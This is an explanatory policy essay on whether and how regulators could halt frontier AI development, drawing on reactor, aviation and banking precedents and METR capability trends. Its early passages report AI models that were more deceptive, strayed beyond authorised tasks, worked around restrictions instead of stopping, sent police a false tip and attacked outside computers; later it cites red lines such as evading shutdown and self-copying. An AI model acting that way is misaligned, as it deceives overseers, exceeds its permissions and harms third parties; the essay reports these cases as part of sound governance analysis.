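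Two months later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

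On 9 October Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. Usually Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, October 2026). In one case Claude had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026) and other press reports.

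The developers behaved much better than FirstEnergy, which hid evidence to keep its reactor running. They disclosed embarrassing facts and accepted some delay without waiting for proof that their systems would cause a disaster. Fear of losing customers or attracting regulation may also have encouraged them to act safely.

But these decisions cost the companies comparatively little. OpenAI paused training and held back a model that nobody was yet paying for, while Anthropic restricted its own tests. None of the companies had to withdraw a product that earned most of its revenue. They also chose how long to pause and judged for themselves when they had solved the problem. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to stop it from resuming, whereas the NRC could turn down a restart plan for Peach Bottom.

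The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the American agency best placed to give a second opinion, but it is weak. It has about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, and it tests models under voluntary agreements with the main developers. In May it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then deleted the announcement at the White House's request. Gold reports that the White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings with other agencies. In June an executive order set up a programme, also voluntary, for reviewing powerful models before release, but companies were still unsure which models it covered.

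### What a stop would put at risk

AI has become important to American economic growth. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Jason Furman, November 2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent counting the accompanying rise in the stock market. US GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so 0.3 per cent is more than $90 billion, about five times what Boeing expected the 737 MAX grounding to cost. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026) reports that the government revised its estimate of annualised growth for the third quarter of 2026 up to 4.3 per cent, partly because of AI investment.

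Those figures overstate what a single order would cost. Furman found that most of the investment is spent on imports, so a fall in investment would reduce American output by a smaller amount. An order against one developer would not stop construction, and the developer's data centres could run older models or serve other customers while training was paused. The larger danger is probably to share prices, since investors might expect regulators to stop other developers next.

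OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported that systems had attacked outside computers during tests. If a regulator traced the attacks to a method the companies shared, it would have reason to stop all three. But Brown and Dinç found that governments were slower to close a failing bank when other banks were also weak.

Rivalry with China adds a pressure that regulators of reactors and banks hardly faced. Gold reports that American officials have been wary of setting rules because regulation might let China get ahead. If the closest Chinese developer is six months behind, a 47-day stop in the United States alone would use up about a quarter of the American lead. A one-sided stop might also do little for safety if the Chinese developer then built the same dangerous system.

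The United States and China have begun to discuss the problem. In September the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). A promise by both countries to stop on the same evidence would answer much of the objection, but neither government has announced one.

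### Pressure to act

An official who ordered a stop might also find more support than the NRC could have expected in 2001. An AP-NORC survey (October 2026) is titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. More than 1,300 leading staff at major technology companies signed an open letter asking the government to create tools for slowing AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and CAISI adviser, told Gold that existing alignment and control methods had a 20 to 30 per cent chance of failing before AI became broadly superhuman.

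On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. They relied on California's law against unfair business practices and quoted the companies' leaders on the dangers, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). An unfair-practices law is an awkward basis for such a broad order, but a lawsuit can still make it harder for regulators to defend delay, as the one over the DC-10 may have done in 1979.

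Industry support should make an order politically easier to issue, as it did when airlines parked their own aircraft before the FAA acted. But a company that sincerely wants limits in general can still resist one on its own product. Anthropic and OpenAI both objected when the government restricted their models earlier in the year.

Congress may eventually settle who has the power to act. At least two bipartisan bills on AI safety were moving through it when Gold wrote. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs a political group campaigning for AI safety legislation, predicted a major law within eight months, though his role gave him some reason to be optimistic.

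### What a 47-day wait would mean

The most capable AI systems may be noticeably different by the time a regulator decides whether to order a shutdown, whereas a reactor changes slowly. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks are in software.

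The NRC let Davis-Besse run for 47 days past its deadline. Since 3.6 months is about 109.6 days, task length would grow over the same wait by a factor of

2^(47 ÷ 109.6) ≈ 1.35

or about 35 per cent. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tests. On this trend, the best model 47 days later would manage about 36 hours.

This doesn't mean that AI would be 35 per cent more dangerous. A model that can work longer on software may be better at breaking into computers, but it may also be better at protecting them, and its willingness to follow instructions is a separate matter. The trend also describes successive models, so a model already in use doesn't become more capable while an official takes seven weeks to decide about it, though its users may find new ways to apply it. A developer might release nothing during those weeks, or release a model far ahead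 of the trend.

Even if the danger did rise with task length, a few weeks would add less than one might expect. Suppose the risk on each day were proportional to the length of task that the best model could complete. It would start at its present level and reach 1.35 times that level only on the last day. Averaged over the 47 days, it would be

(1.346 − 1) ÷ ln 1.346 ≈ 1.16

times its starting level. An official who ignored the growth would therefore underestimate the total risk of waiting by 14 per cent, since the true figure would be 16 per cent higher than the estimate. Nobody knows the starting risk anywhere near that precisely. The growth becomes important when a wait lasts for many months.

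| Length of wait | Earlier case with the same length | Task length at the end | Total risk, compared with no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | FAA after the Ethiopian Airlines crash | 2% longer | 1% higher |
| 22 days | California DMV before suspending Cruise | 15% longer | 7% higher |
| 47 days | Davis-Besse | 35% longer | 16% higher |
| 90 days | Normal limit for closing a critically undercapitalised bank | 77% longer | 35% higher |
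| 632 days | DC-10 cargo door | 54 times as long | 13 times as high |

The last row extends a recent trend over almost two years, and few trends that steep last so long. But it shows why repeated short postponements would be worse in AI than in the reactor example, where the daily risk stayed the same.

The growth also makes evidence go out of date. If a thorough evaluation takes seven weeks, its results may describe a model that the developer has already replaced. This is a reason to stop first and test afterwards when a pause costs little. A developer can save a partly trained model and continue later, so most of the cost of a short training pause builds up day by day, as it does for a parked aircraft. But if a model is withdrawn from customers, businesses that depend on it incur losses on the first day.

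### Limits set in advance

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). Each limit would in effect be a fixed trigger, like the capital ratios for banks, but it would depend on an agreement among developers unless governments made it law.

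Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's perplexity figures four days later and offered to cooperate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought that using it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. His company would be subject to the limits, but his concern about manipulation is realistic, because banks adjusted their accounts to stay above the capital thresholds.

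Kaplan also revealed a weakness in California's SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that were more capable than any before them. The law may therefore count a less capable model as a frontier model while excluding a more capable one that took less computing power to train.

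AI Futures Project discussed another option, which would let only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier carry out or assist AI research. At METR's doubling rate, nine months is two and a half doublings, so those systems could handle tasks less than a fifth as long as the newest systems could. This rule avoids measuring capability, and an inspector can check a date more easily than a forecast of danger. But a reader objected that it is hard to say when training ends, since developers keep adjusting their models, and that capabilities would build up without real-world experience of how the new models behave.

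Baroness Kidron proposed reversing the burden of proof. Under her separate amendment to the British bill, certain AI products would need approval from the government's AI Security Institute before anyone could offer them in Britain. Providers would have to show that their products could not cross "red lines" such as evading shutdown, copying themselves dangerously or helping to develop biological weapons. This resembles the reasonable assurance standard for reactors, but it is stricter, because tests can seldom prove that a model is incapable of something. Some of the lines are also vague. A hostile official might apply the one on "deceiving or manipulating populations at scale" to almost any popular chatbot.

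In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose leaving development unrestricted for now and preparing governments to act later. They want officials to gather information from developers, protect whistleblowers, build the capacity to test models, and write definitions they can update quickly. They argue that governments will start too late if they wait until the danger is unmistakable, and that preparation costs taxpayers money but hardly slows innovation.

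Preparation would help with CAISI's lack of expertise. Preparation that gave inspectors a legal right of access would also help because, as a reader of AI Futures Project pointed out, developers can withdraw the access they now grant voluntarily. But preparation doesn't address forbearance. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had expert staff, flexible authority and a finished order, and still chose to wait.

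A government could abuse any of these powers by calling a model dangerous because it finds the developer inconvenient, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this concern credible. Court review and a prompt report to Parliament, as in the British clause, would make such abuse more visible, but they would also expose honest officials to the blame that makes regulators hesitate.

Critics also point to the benefits that would be lost. Brookings warned that a moratorium would delay uses of AI in medicine, education and legal services. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulatory friction, and notes that researchers had just used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated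 70 per cent of websites, so a stop could deprive defenders of such tools. These are good reasons to keep a stop short and narrow, but they are weaker objections to an order aimed at one model than to the nationwide moratorium Brookings discussed.

Brookings also doubted that anyone could detect secret training, because data and computing power are easy to obtain and have many legitimate uses. That is a serious problem for a ban covering every company and university, but less so for one covering only the handful of developers with the largest data centres. However, Kaplan's figures suggest that a frontier model needs less computing power than outsiders had assumed.

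A stop also needs conditions for ending it. Brookings predicted that as a six-month moratorium ran out, people would disagree over whether to extend it, lift it or replace it with different rules, leaving companies unable to plan. The groundings and reactor closures lasted longer than expected because regulators found new problems or had no criteria for a restart. The British clause would make a company report what went wrong and take steps to prevent a recurrence before resuming, but it leaves the standard for judging those steps to later regulations.
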